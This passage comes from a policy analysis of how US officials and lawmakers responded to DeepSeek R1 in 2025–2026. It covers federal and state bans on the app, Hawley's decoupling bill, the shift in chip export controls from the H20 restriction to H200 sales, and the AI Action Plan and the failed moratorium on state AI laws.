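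Their evidence on data is fairly good. The committee found that Americans' data passed through infrastructure connected to a company that Washington had designated as a Chinese military company, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. This is presumably China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company. GZERO Media's *First US DeepSeek ban could be on the horizon* reports that DeepSeek's privacy policy allows it to send user data to China Mobile. Beijing therefore has an opportunity to read what Americans type, but this doesn't prove that any official has done so. The committee also says that DeepSeek sends the data "covertly", although its published privacy policy allows the transfer.

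The committee said that DeepSeek altered or suppressed up to 85% of responses to suit the Party (Taipei Times, 2025). The figure is believable only for questions on subjects such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights, since the Party has no position on most of what people ask a chatbot. The committee describes both automatic filtering and built-in bias. Running the weights locally avoids a filter in the app, but not a bias from training.

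The committee also claimed that DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through shell companies and other intermediaries, and repeated the claim in its weekly newsletter, *The Select* (2025). DeepSeek's account of V3 mentions only H800s, which were legal when it got them, and Nvidia had said that DeepSeek's work complied with the rules. The committee was still demanding answers from Nvidia when it released the report, so it probably did not have the whole story. If the committee was right, somebody had broken export law, which would be a reason to enforce that law but has no bearing on whether a government clerk can safely use the app.

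The main recommendations were about chips. The committee wanted broader export controls, better enforcement and preparation for "strategic surprise" in advanced AI, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. The committee put the American lead at about three months instead of the usual 18, shorter than the six months Anthropic later estimated.

### From a stalled bill to a federal ban

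The simplest bill in Congress on DeepSeek would ban the app from federal devices, as an earlier law did with TikTok. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, proposed it in early February 2025, citing surveillance and misinformation, according to ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices*. The bill's official record, U.S. Congress' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), lists eleven Democrats and six Republicans as cosponsors. The bill was still in its first committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's page on the act, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

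There is no sign that anybody fought it. More likely, members lost interest because agencies were already banning the app and Congress could put the same idea into a bill that was certain to pass. Lawfare notes that Congress did so in the annual defense act, which became law in December 2025.

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek, by its parent, High-Flyer, or by companies that High-Flyer funds or partly owns. Contractors may not use such AI in their work for the Pentagon either. The section covers the weights as well as the app, but the secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, military operations and critical missions. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* requires intelligence agencies only to remove the DeepSeek "application" and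 any successor application or service from national security systems. Read literally, this arguably still lets the CIA, which is not part of the Pentagon, run the weights on its own machines.

Civilian agencies came last, on 24 July 2026, when Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered them to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they had, along with other companies' products built on its models. The department did not publish the order until October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the text in detail. Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception and needed a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical mission.

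The order's reasons are narrower than its ban. Mullin's department describes DeepSeek as privately owned, whereas OpenAI had called it state-controlled. Most of the dangers the department lists come from using DeepSeek's own service: servers in China, the collection of personal data, and security flaws in the iPhone app. Its main point about the weights, that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", is weak support for banning a product that uses them but never contacts China.

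The wider ban is also difficult to enforce. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls tracking third-party products a major challenge. DeepSeek had used R1's output to train smaller versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and anyone can build on those too. An agency that buys a program for summarizing documents may not know that the program contains one of these models, and it is unclear whether the order's phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" covers such a program.

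The American measures treat the app and the weights as follows:

| Measure | Who must comply | App | Weights run locally | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's order | State agencies; contractors on state equipment | Banned | Probably allowed | Adopted February 2025 |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Federal agencies | Would be banned | Probably allowed | In committee in July 2026 |
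| Defense act, section 6604 | Intelligence agencies | Banned on national security systems | Unclear | Law since December 2025 |
| Defense act, section 1532 | Pentagon and its contractors | Banned | Banned | Law since December 2025 |
| Homeland Security order | Civilian agencies | Banned | Banned | Issued July 2026 |

Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). The administration also held off putting DeepSeek on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, which would have restricted American companies' dealings with it, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, a June 2026 post on the blog Awesome Capital.

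Moolenaar welcomed the Homeland Security order and linked it to his committee's investigation. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he called the order a "commonsense AI guardrail" and asked Congress to pass his bill, which would keep all AI from foreign adversaries off federal systems. The order cites his committee's report in a footnote, so the report may have had some influence. But the order came 15 months after the report, and it also cites DeepSeek's privacy policy and a technical study of the app, which would have supported most of the order without the report.

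### Other governments

Italy and South Korea dealt with the app under ordinary data-protection law, so their regulators did not have to argue that the nation was in danger. On 30 January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company gave unsatisfactory answers about what data it collected. In February, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea at the regulator's urging, then resumed them in late April after revising its privacy policy.

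Australia and Taiwan blocked DeepSeek on government devices as a security risk. Australia issued a mandatory security direction to federal agencies, and Taiwan's digital ministry cited information security. South Korea also restricted DeepSeek on government computers that February, in addition to its privacy case.

The privacy regulators used milder language but affected far more people, because their actions covered the general public, while the security directives applied only to public employees. They also left DeepSeek a way to return to the market, since it could rewrite its privacy policy but could do little about an objection to the laws of its home country. Because both regulators were concerned with personal data, they had no reason to stop people from running the model's weights on their own computers.

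The United States has no general federal law on data protection, so no American regulator could easily have copied Italy. Federal officials did have several laws they could use to remove suspect suppliers from government systems. This may partly explain why Washington treated what was mostly a privacy problem as a security problem.

### Hawley's bill

On 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares fell, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill that covered far more than government devices. His announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, mentions DeepSeek and says "American economic superiority" requires cutting China off from American ingenuity. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), contains three kinds of bans.

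- **Trade:** After 180 days, nobody could import AI technology or intellectual property from China, or export it there.
- **Research:** No American could do AI research in China, or work on AI with any Chinese university, laboratory or company. Americans also could not transfer information about AI research directly to or from China.
- **Investment:** After a year, no American could knowingly lend to or hold a stake in a Chinese company that works on AI and also helps the military, develops surveillance or is implicated in human rights abuses.

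The definitions make the trade ban much broader than it sounds. "Technology" includes memory chips, hard drives and operating systems made to run AI. "Intellectual property" includes any copyrighted work that could contribute to AI, which would cover most Chinese research papers on the subject. An American professor who emailed a draft about AI to a co-author in Beijing would break the research ban. The bill does not define "importation", so it is unclear whether downloading R1 would count, but a prosecutor could plausibly argue that it does. Hawley's bill makes no exception for running the weights safely at home.

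Anyone who willfully broke the trade ban would face the criminal penalties in export-control law, which go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. For breaking the research ban, an organization could be fined up to $100 million and an individual up to $1 million, but neither would face a prison term. Offenders would lose their federal contracts, licenses and grants, and would be barred from federal funding for five years. The government could also sue them for triple damages. The bill also adds the research offense to the "aggravated felonies" for which the government can deport immigrants, including permanent residents.

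Hawley's staff seem to have drafted the bill quickly. The investment section relies on a definition of "Chinese entity of concern" that is missing from the provision it cites, and "tensor processing unit", a type of AI chip, is misspelled as "tenor processing unit". Of all the proposals in this period, this one looks most like a direct response to the alarm over DeepSeek, though Hawley may have had the idea earlier.

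In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (2025), Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie argued that the bill would stifle innovation and damage the technical dominance it was meant to protect. DeepSeek's work supports their argument. Its engineers had published their methods for training a model cheaply, and a law that discouraged Americans from reading and using such work would mostly have hurt Americans. A defender could reply that China also learns from American research and has more to learn. But American researchers publish a great deal openly, and the bill could not have stopped Chinese engineers from reading it.

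No other senator cosponsored Hawley's bill, according to BillTrack50. It went to the Judiciary Committee on the day he introduced it and was still there in July 2026, according to PolicySoup. Like the device bill, it will lapse in January.

### Why the device bans succeeded, and whether they were exceptional

Banning DeepSeek from government devices caused little disruption. Federal employees could use an American chatbot that was at least as good, and hardly any American company lost a sale. Hawley's bill would have affected chipmakers, universities, electronics importers and every start-up building on a Chinese open model. A senator could have agreed with everything Hawley said about China and still concluded that his bill would harm America more than DeepSeek had.

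The narrow bans also rarely needed a vote, because agency heads and governors could issue them. The one narrow ban that needed its own law is stuck in committee, like Hawley's bill. Acceptance of the threat therefore does not fully explain the difference.

A device ban is probably exceptional under Floyd's definition, though not necessarily under others, since the defense act is a new law that names a foreign company as a security risk. But Congress and successive administrations had made such bans almost routine. The Homeland Security order relies on a 2018 statute that grew out of a ban on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* places the DeepSeek provisions in a series of similar bans. The best known, in the defense act for fiscal year 2019, covered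 equipment from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. The TikTok ban followed in 2022, and in December 2025 regulators barred imports of new models of Chinese drones, according to KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) allows for such routine measures, because governments that face a recurring kind of threat build permanent institutions to deal with it and no longer have to argue each case as an emergency.

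Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, made a related complaint about the Homeland Security order, objecting to the "overstretching of the concept of national security" (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*). Beijing had proposed limits on exports of its own advanced AI models the week before.

Washington also uses the 2018 law against companies that are not from rival countries. The first order it published under the law, in September 2025, excluded the Swiss software company Acronis from intelligence contracts, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The Defense Department later used the same law to remove Anthropic from its supply chain, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision, as Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports.

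## Chip export controls: from the H20 restriction to H200 sales

Restricting chip sales to China cost Nvidia billions of dollars, while banning DeepSeek from government computers cost American companies almost nothing. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20, the best AI chip that Nvidia could still sell to China without a license. But in December it agreed to let China buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power. This reversal is the hardest fact to reconcile with the view that the alarm over DeepSeek produced lasting security policy, because Amodei and the leaders of the House committee on China had asked for tighter chip limits above all.

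### What R1 showed about the controls

People disagreed from the start about what R1 had proved. Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, asked fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, for their views that week. One of them, Rush Doshi, described two camps. The "hypers" believed DeepSeek had obtained chips despite the controls, or had learned to manage with fewer, and that the controls were therefore a mistake. The "downplayers" suspected that DeepSeek had a secret supply of advanced chips, and expected the controls to keep hurting China because future AI would need more computing power.

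Both camps accepted that DeepSeek might have had chips it was not supposed to have. They disagreed about whether that was a reason to drop the controls or to enforce them. Doshi leaned towards enforcement. He thought DeepSeek had "almost certainly benefited from loopholes" that the government could close, and he called it premature to weaken the controls.

Michael Horowitz, another fellow, said that export controls "generally just buy you time". On this view, a good Chinese model in January 2025 was not very surprising, because companies keep using the chips they already own for years after a ban. V3 fits this view, since DeepSeek trained it on H800s it had obtained before the ban. But the theory is hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that the shortage is still to come. Clark's suspicion that a lack of chips delayed DeepSeek's next major model in 2025 gives the theory some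 support, though he works for a competitor that wants stricter controls.

Sebastian Elbaum argued that scarcity had made DeepSeek more inventive, citing the company's work to get around its chips' limited bandwidth. Kat Duffy concluded that American pressure could make China the leader in cheap, energy-saving AI, which many countries want more than they want the largest models.

Elbaum is convincing about the slow links, but less so about V3's other savings, since American companies also wanted to spend less on computing. DeepSeek also published its methods, so other companies can use them. If a new technique doubles what everyone can get from a chip, a company with ten times as many chips still has ten times as much computing. This objection does not affect Duffy's point, because who has the most computing does not matter to a government that needs only a cheap, adequate model.

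Better evidence about DeepSeek's chips would have settled part of the dispute. SemiAnalysis had claimed that the company had H20s and banned H100s as well as H800s, but this was still unconfirmed in June 2025, when an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, but neither Nvidia nor the official published proof.

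Even supplying DeepSeek with H800s may have broken export rules. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the Institute for Progress, the think tank where Tim Fist works, argued that the machine used to train V3 was "likely in breach" of American restrictions on chips for Chinese supercomputers. Under those restrictions, supplying chips for a large enough machine could be illegal even if the chips were legal to sell individually. The think tank was campaigning for limits on the H20 at the time, and it claimed only that a breach was likely. If it was right, V3 is evidence of weak enforcement more than of a bad rule.

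### From restriction to sale

The administration made five main decisions about chips between April 2025 and November 2026. None of the reasons officials gave for them was about DeepSeek.

| Date | Decision | Main reasons officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers |
| 13 May 2025 | End of the diffusion rule | Burdens on American companies; harm to relations with other countries |
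| July and August 2025 | Return of H20 sales, with a share of revenue for the government | A trade deal with China; keeping Chinese developers on American technology |
| 8 December 2025 (rule of 15 January 2026) | H200 sales to approved Chinese customers | American jobs and revenue; American leadership in AI |
| 16 November 2026 | Controls on remote access to chips | Evasion through data centers in other countries |

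The H20 restriction is the measure that most plausibly resulted from the alarm. It was not in the baseline, and Amodei had asked for it ten weeks before it was imposed. R1 had also made the chip more important, because the H20 is slow at training models but good at running them, and a model that reasons at length before it answers needs a lot of computation to run. Nellis and Freifeld note that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had been ordering more H20s because of demand for DeepSeek's models.

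Yet Nvidia (2025) told investors that the government's reason was the risk that the H20 would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A Commerce Department spokesperson added only that the department was acting on the president's directive to protect "national and economic security". Officials had also been discussing limits on the H20 since Biden's presidency. DeepSeek may well have hastened the decision, but Floyd's test requires officials to have used it as their justification, and they did not. They also did not have to persuade Congress or the public, since they could impose the requirement by notifying the company. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for surplus H20 stock and purchase commitments, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion in H20 sales.

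Five weeks later the administration loosened a different control. The Commerce Department said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would not enforce Biden's worldwide licensing system. Companies would have had to start complying two days later. The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It also warned the public about letting American chips train Chinese AI models, though it did not name DeepSeek, the obvious example.

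Outside government, FDD's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a comment to the Commerce Department from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, cites DeepSeek's open models, chip smuggling and the alleged copying of American models. It calls for stricter limits on countries that might pass chips to China and easier access for allies. The foundation dated its comment 15 May, after the department had already given up the rule the foundation wanted to strengthen. Less than four months after the DeepSeek alarm, the government was therefore no longer enforcing all the export controls it had inherited.

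In July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licenses to sell the H20 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets and said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. The arrangement was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It was also hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind April's restriction, since giving the Treasury a share of the revenue does not reduce any danger that an H20 in a Chinese supercomputer poses to the United States. A defender of the deal would have to argue that the danger had always been small or that the benefits of selling outweighed it.

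The H200 decision went much further. Trump announced it on 8 December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months before the formal change in January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications. Nvidia could send China at most one H200 for every two it had shipped to American customers, and had to show that these sales would not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test samples. Because testing brought chips made in Taiwan into the United States, the government could collect a 25% import tariff and avoid the problem of taxing exports.

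The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers outside China, so ByteDance could get permission for H200s more easily in Beijing than in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeated in May that Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed licenses. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, was pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster.

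The bureau justified the January rule's looser controls on security grounds, calling the change "necessary to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, though it could have used the same words to justify a ban on the H200.

### The security argument for selling

Nvidia and its supporters in the administration argued that selling chips keeps China dependent on the United States. Fortune (2025) reports that Huang had long complained that export controls would encourage Chinese companies to make their own chips and shut American companies out of the market. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding that market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

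The argument for selling chips to China depends on software. Developers write AI programs for a particular family of chips, and moving to another is expensive. Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep writing for them, and the models they give away will run best on American hardware wherever people use them. If Washington cuts them off, they will turn to Huawei, which will gain the money and experience to improve its chips and eventually export them. Sales also give Washington leverage, because it can threaten to stop them.

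Whether this works depends on whether Nvidia's chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. Suppose Chinese factories can make 100 units of computing a year and Chinese customers want 300. If Nvidia sells 100, Huawei and its competitors still sell everything they can make, and China ends up with twice as much computing. If the factories could make all 300, Nvidia's 100 would displace Chinese chips, as Huang hopes. American controls on chipmaking equipment and high-speed memory are meant to limit Chinese output. The better they work, the weaker the case for selling H200s, at least in the short run. Huang could still reply that customers who get used to Nvidia's software will keep using it after the shortage ends.

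Beijing's behavior supports part of the argument. AsiaOne reports that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but that in November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not allow large-scale imports. Chinese companies needed the computing, but the government wanted to rely less on American technology. Chinese officials apparently agree with Huang that buying Nvidia's chips creates dependence, and limited the purchases for that reason. This makes it difficult for Washington to carry out a policy of making China dependent.

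### Opposition in Congress

Schumer attacked the H200 decision on the Senate floor the day after Trump announced it. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision*, he called the sales dangerous, said China would use the chips to strengthen its military, and accused Trump of "selling out America" for a deal with Xi. He did not mention DeepSeek, but he used the words "danger" and "security", neither of which he had used when he talked about DeepSeek in January.

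On the day of Trump's announcement, the Justice Department acted against a chip-smuggling operation and declared that whoever controls these chips will control AI, and that whoever controls AI "will control the future". Schumer read the department's statement aloud and asked why Republicans were not outraged. He wanted the president to reverse course but did not propose a bill to force him to.

Some Republicans objected to selling China advanced chips. Tom Cotton of Arkansas joined Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, in a resolution on American dominance in AI. According to WGMD's *Senators Coons and Cotton Lead Bipartisan Push to Protect U.S. Dominance*, the resolution describes China's attempt to overtake America in AI as a "clear and imminent threat", held back mainly by a lack of computing power. It applauds efforts to deny China advanced chips and calls on the government to put American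 buyers first. The resolution has all the elements of threat grammar, namely an adversary, urgency and a measure, but a resolution of this kind only expresses an opinion.

According to the senators' announcement, the United States has 43 to 120 times as much computing power as China. That range is too wide to be much use in deciding how many chips to sell. Both sides can also use the estimate, since Cotton and Coons treat the lead as something to protect, while Nvidia could answer that a lead that large would survive some exports.

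Several bills would go further. The House passed one by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to chips that Chinese companies rent remotely. Senate proposals would let Congress review licenses for advanced chips and have the Commerce Department track where chips go, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). None was law in early December 2026. Congress had long agreed that Chinese AI was a security problem, but it had left the formal decision with the Commerce Department under a 2018 statute. Taking that decision back would require the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

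### Smuggling and the position in late 2026

The United States next tightened the controls after a smuggling scandal. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese companies, and American authorities are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. In November 2026 Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, but Nvidia's board soon reinstated him.

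On 16 November, days after the resignation, the department issued a rule on remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from evading existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Exporters now need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese-owned companies with more computing power than about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that many sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses. The rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its control on exporting the weights of powerful American models.

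The scandal may have affected the timing more than the content, since Lawler had introduced his bill on remote access the year before. Within the administration, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late on Megaspeed, and according to the bureau's own announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Weighing a security measure against a trade truce is ordinary politics, even when the measure concerns an adversary's access to AI.

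The day after the rule appeared, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the previous quarter. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why shipments had stopped or say whether the halt was permanent. China's import limits are as likely a reason as any US action.

On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He blamed a complicated supply chain and denied that Nvidia had broken export rules. He said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, but had stopped selling to it after getting the impression that "they didn’t want us to look at all the boxes" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*,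 2026). Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, enough to matter to Amodei's argument about the limits of smuggling, though nobody has shown how many of them reached China. Senators want to know what the government knew, and one Republican has demanded the letters that would show what the Commerce Department told Nvidia about Megaspeed (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026).

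The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told the hearing that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that losing was not an option (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang agreed that America must win the AI race (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). But Scott wanted to block chip sales to China, and Huang had spent years trying to get them allowed. Their shared belief in a race did not settle whether selling H200s to China would help America win or lose, but it meant that Nvidia had to present its sales as good for the country and not only for its shareholders.

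## Deregulation: the AI Action Plan and the attempt to block state AI laws

Officials never cited DeepSeek as a reason for their main decisions on chips. David Sacks did cite it to defend revoking Biden's AI order, but only after the order had been revoked. Alarm over DeepSeek could still have pushed the administration further toward deregulation, or helped it persuade people who had doubts.

At the time, it was not obvious that the alarm favored fewer rules. Within days of the fall in share prices, the law firm Mintz told its clients in *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump's AI Agenda* that R1 called the administration's hands-off approach into question. If DeepSeek had used loopholes in the chip controls, officials who wanted tighter controls had a new argument. Mintz expected a struggle between these officials and the deregulators but did not predict who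 would win.

### Vance in Paris

Two weeks after the alarm, governments met in Paris for the third of the AI summits that Britain started in 2023 to discuss safety. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity instead, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and that limits on development would favor the leading companies. His examples of bad regulation were European, chiefly the EU's rules on online content and personal data.

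Vance could have made these arguments without DeepSeek. As a senator in July 2024, he had already made the same point about established companies. He also told the summit that the administration's coming action plan followed from a recent executive order, which Trump had signed before the alarm over DeepSeek.

A later part of the speech comes closer to DeepSeek. In a passage reproduced by the transcript service Grabien, Vance warned Europeans against working with authoritarian regimes and against the cheap, subsidized technology they export, such as surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. Some listeners must have thought of R1, but he did not name it, and NBC News' *Vance warns against 'tightening the screws' on AI in rebuff of Europe* notes that he did not name China either. The passage uses threat grammar, with an enemy that infiltrates other countries' networks. But Vance used it to urge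 Europe to choose its partners carefully, and he argued for deregulation on the grounds of innovation and growth.

The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration, though more than 60 countries did, including China. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, describe its pledges to make AI open, inclusive, ethical, safe and "sustainable for people and the planet". They call the Trump administration the "glaring outlier", although Britain also declined to sign, complaining that the text included too little about national security and global governance.

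The White House gave no immediate reason for its refusal. The wording of the declaration seems a likelier obstacle than fear of losing a race with China, because the administration was removing language about inclusion and climate from federal policy at the time. The race is a poor explanation because the declaration was not binding and China had accepted the same terms.

### The Action Plan

Executive Order 14179 had called for an action plan, and the White House published it on 23 July, one day after the order's deadline. R1 therefore does not explain why the plan exists or when it was published.

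The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a race for "global dominance" that America must win, "Just like we won the space race". This is the closest the plan comes to the Sputnik comparison. Like Schumer, it recalls the American victory but not the fear Sputnik caused. It credits Trump with acting decisively in his "first days in office" and cites the January order. The main text does not mention DeepSeek.

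*White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) summarizes the plan as a bid for supremacy in the race with China. That is a fair reading of its purpose, but the plan mentions China surprisingly rarely. It contrasts China's rapid expansion of its power grid with decades of American stagnation, and this is the only specific area in which it describes China as doing better. It also directs the Commerce Department to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and criticizes Chinese companies for trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

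The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) shows that much of the plan isn't deregulation. Agencies were to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission had opened under Biden. But the plan also calls for new export controls on parts for chipmaking machines. It would require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It would also bar the government from buying language models with "top-down ideological bias", which adds a condition for AI companies even though the administration objected to such conditions.

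Most of the main measures had a precedent from before the alarm:

| Measure in the plan | Policy before 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Repeal of federal rules that hinder AI | Executive Order 14179, January 2025 |
| Federal land for data centers | Biden's order on AI infrastructure, 14 January 2025 |
| Better enforcement of chip controls, and new controls on chipmaking parts | Controls since October 2022 |
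| Support for open-weight models | Biden's Commerce Department advised against restricting them in July 2024 |
| Tests of Chinese models for censorship and backdoors | None in the baseline |
| Less AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws | None in the baseline |

The tests of Chinese models most obviously suggest DeepSeek's influence, but so does the section on open models, where the reasoning had changed. Biden's officials had mostly asked whether open models were too risky to allow. Trump's plan says America needs "leading open models founded on American values", since such models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". This argument makes much more sense after a Chinese open model has topped the American app charts. But the measures are modest, and include cheaper access to computing for researchers, through a pilot program that began in January 2024, and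 meetings to encourage small businesses to use open models. R1 probably gave the administration a better reason for a policy it would have been inclined to adopt anyway.

### The ten-year moratorium

The plan's funding clause, by contrast, came three weeks after the Senate rejected a much stronger measure against state AI laws.

In May 2025, House Republicans put a moratorium on state and local AI laws into their tax and spending bill. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that for ten years no state, city or county could have enforced a law aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The bill contained no federal rules to replace those it would have suspended.

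The proposal was older than R1. Thierer (2024) asked Congress for a "learning period moratorium" on burdensome new AI regulation in June 2024, and Tech Policy Press credits him with proposing the idea first. When R1 came out, the moratorium's supporters needed only a reason for Congress to act.

At the April 2025 House hearing on DeepSeek, Republican members said that preempting state AI laws could help America compete with the company, according to MLex's *Blocking state AI proposals debated at US House hearing on DeepSeek*. R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* recounts that the chairman, Jay Obernolte, began by asking Adam Thierer about the spread of state AI bills. Five weeks after the hearing, a House committee approved the moratorium on state AI laws. This is the closest connection between R1 and any attempt at deregulation.

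Even so, Thierer's record suggests that R1 did little to change what he proposed. He had wanted a moratorium when he thought America was comfortably ahead, and he still wanted one when he thought China had caught up. These positions are consistent, since a policy that speeds up innovation can help a country whether it is ahead or behind. But if he would recommend the moratorium in either case, China's progress is not much of an argument for it.

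Others made the case without citing DeepSeek. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, said in announcing a May hearing that the way to beat China "is to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The Washington Times (2025) reported that House Republicans worried that foreign governments were already writing the world's rules for AI. On 21 May, Thierer again told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that a moratorium would help companies compete with China. He compared it to a 2004 law that limited regulation of private spaceflight, an approach nearly the opposite of the public program that followed Sputnik.

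There was also a good argument for preemption that did not depend on a race with China. An essay in Lawfare argues that a bill like California's SB 1047 would effectively regulate AI development nationwide, because so many leading models come from California. Technology companies also had an obvious interest in facing fewer laws. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and that Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also supported it.

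### Why the Senate refused

Few opponents of the moratorium doubted that China was a serious rival. Haley Stevens, the senior Democrat at the April hearing, had said in her opening statement that R1 showed that America had a "peer competitor", though not that China had passed America (Stevens (2025)). Opponents objected that the moratorium would remove protections Americans already had. Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. So did consumer groups, unions and religious organizations.

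Senate rules keep measures with no real effect on the budget out of budget bills, so Cruz's version tied the moratorium to federal money for internet access. Axios (2025) reports that some Republicans disliked the risk this posed to popular internet grants, and that some valued their states' AI laws.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed to a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. She then abandoned it, saying the language could still let large technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She thought Congress should first pass its own protections for children and for privacy, but did not object to preemption in principle. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who joined her in proposing to remove the moratorium,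 also wanted America to lead in AI and argued that a federal framework could speed this up (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*).

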